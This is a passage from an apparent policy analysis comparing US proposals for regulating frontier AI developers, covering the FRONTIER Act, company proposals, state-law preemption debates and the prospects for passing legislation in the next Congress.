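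| How can a decision be challenged and ended? | No known procedure | No appeal, though CAISI can't block a release | Court review, with provisional orders that can lapse | A departmental hearing, then a federal court, and stated criteria for lifting an order | No stated route for developers |

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to answering all six questions. According to a July summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the Secretary would also bear the burden of justifying a suspension, and one federal trial court in Washington would hear every case. The Act is weakest on measurement because evaluators can propose different methods, so two of them could reach different answers about the same model.

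Anthropic gives numbers for coverage and describes its remedies in detail, but it leaves Congress to choose between an agency order and a court order. It is fair to leave that choice to elected legislators, but nobody can enforce the proposal until they decide.

OpenAI is precise about the limits on government but vague about the threshold, the length of the deadline and the penalties, which would determine how much the company itself had to do. Khan separates the duties for detecting violations from those for punishing them, and finds punishment the least developed part.

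Cantwell's firmest commitment is to an audit before release. Most of her other commitments depend on NIST, which writes standards but has little experience enforcing them. Her standards can be "enforceable" only if the statute gives another body the power to inspect and to impose fines.

The Accord may have slightly more force than its text suggests. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that the Federal Trade Commission might punish a company that breaks its public promise. But the promise would have to be specific enough to break, and several of the Accord's promises concern standards each company writes for itself.

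### The objections from both sides

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, likes the Accord because companies can pick an auditor without a government licence and adjust their controls as models change, but it complains that the document leaves companies unsure when, how and on what grounds the government may intervene. A clear statute would answer that complaint better than another voluntary text.

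In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) argues of Cantwell's framework that a federal law can help consumers and industry only if it replaces state law, because a patchwork of rules is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, made a similar case on the panel that Keith covered. He said inconsistent rules burden small businesses most, and cited online safety laws that require companies to verify ages while restricting the data they would use to do it.

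CCIA estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this would come from extra tax revenue due to faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general. States enacted 131 AI laws in 2025, by CCIA's count, and few of them deal with catastrophic risk.

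Frontier developers face a much smaller patchwork of state laws. California, New York and Illinois all use a 10^26 FLOP threshold and require similar frameworks and reports, as Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) explains. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law and said the three states were beginning to create "a de facto national framework". The laws differ on audits and reporting deadlines, but a company that trains such models can afford to follow the strictest version. Londono's argument is stronger for the hundreds of other state bills than for these three laws.

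The coalition that wrote to Senate leaders in September has the opposite objection. In its letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, it asks for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The July text of the FRONTIER Act meets the demand for audits but not the one on state law. It partly meets the demand for government standards, because the Under Secretary sets minimum requirements and each company writes the rest of its own framework. Trahan's November summary meets most of the demand on state law.

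The coalition is right that a company shouldn't decide how much risk the public must accept. But an agency in Washington would struggle to write every technical control, since the controls go out of date and most of the expertise is in the companies. A workable division would have the government set the required result and the tests, while developers choose how to reach it. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center suggested on the same panel that Congress match the strongest state protections. Ordinary legal rules could then settle any direct conflicts. His approach would give industry something close to a single standard without asking states to rely on a weaker one.

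### What Congress could pass

Bills from the current Congress lapse when it ends in early January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act and competing bills. Democrats will then hold the House by at least 259 to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, so even a united Democratic caucus would need four Republican votes.

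Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get those four, and counts Josh Hawley and John Kennedy among the Republicans who have pushed for action. He advocates strong rules, and the record so far is less encouraging. The law firm Buchanan reported in the summer that the Senate Commerce Committee had postponed work on its AI bills because the parties had not agreed. Senators then left for the election recess without advancing a package.

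President Trump's veto would be harder to overcome. On the latest count, an override would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, assuming everyone votes and no Democrat defects.

Preemption makes it harder to find enough votes. Steve Scalise, the House Republican leader, told an interviewer in the summer that his party was "trying to get AI preemption". Trahan may now advance her bill without Jay Obernolte, its Republican co-author, who had not accepted her changes. But Republicans disagree about preemption. Fiefia opposes a broad version, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. No party leader has publicly offered to delay preemption until the federal system works, but that bargain might attract some votes from each side, because industry would eventually get one set of rules and states would keep theirs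 until then.

Annual spending and defence bills offer another route, since a president who vetoes one risks a government shutdown or a delay to the defence budget. Wiblin suggests using them to fund CAISI properly. That money would pay for the early steps in the timetable, so CAISI could hire staff and publish test methods before Congress agrees on any duty for developers.

Congress is likely to act on chip controls first. Members of both parties want to add them to the defence bill for fiscal 2027, and House leaders of both parties have voiced support. Nvidia's reinstatement of Jensen Huang on 23 November, after Trump lobbied its board, gave lawmakers another reason to act. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring also expects that Congress may restrict chip exports before the new members arrive. The firm thinks divided government makes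 the scope and timing of other AI laws uncertain.

Bills that are hard for a president to veto are also hard for members of Congress to vote against, which is why the 2025 moratorium was put in a large budget bill. A future defence bill could preempt state law without including the federal duties meant to replace it. Members who want those duties to come first should check the bill for a preemption clause before they vote for the funding.

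Committees can hold hearings without 60 Senate votes or the president's signature. From January, they can ask developers under oath how much computing power they use for automated research and which safety tests they never published. The answers would help Congress set thresholds that are now mostly guesses. But several committees want to handle the subject, and Lau and colleagues relay a report that some incoming leaders were lobbying against a single select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.
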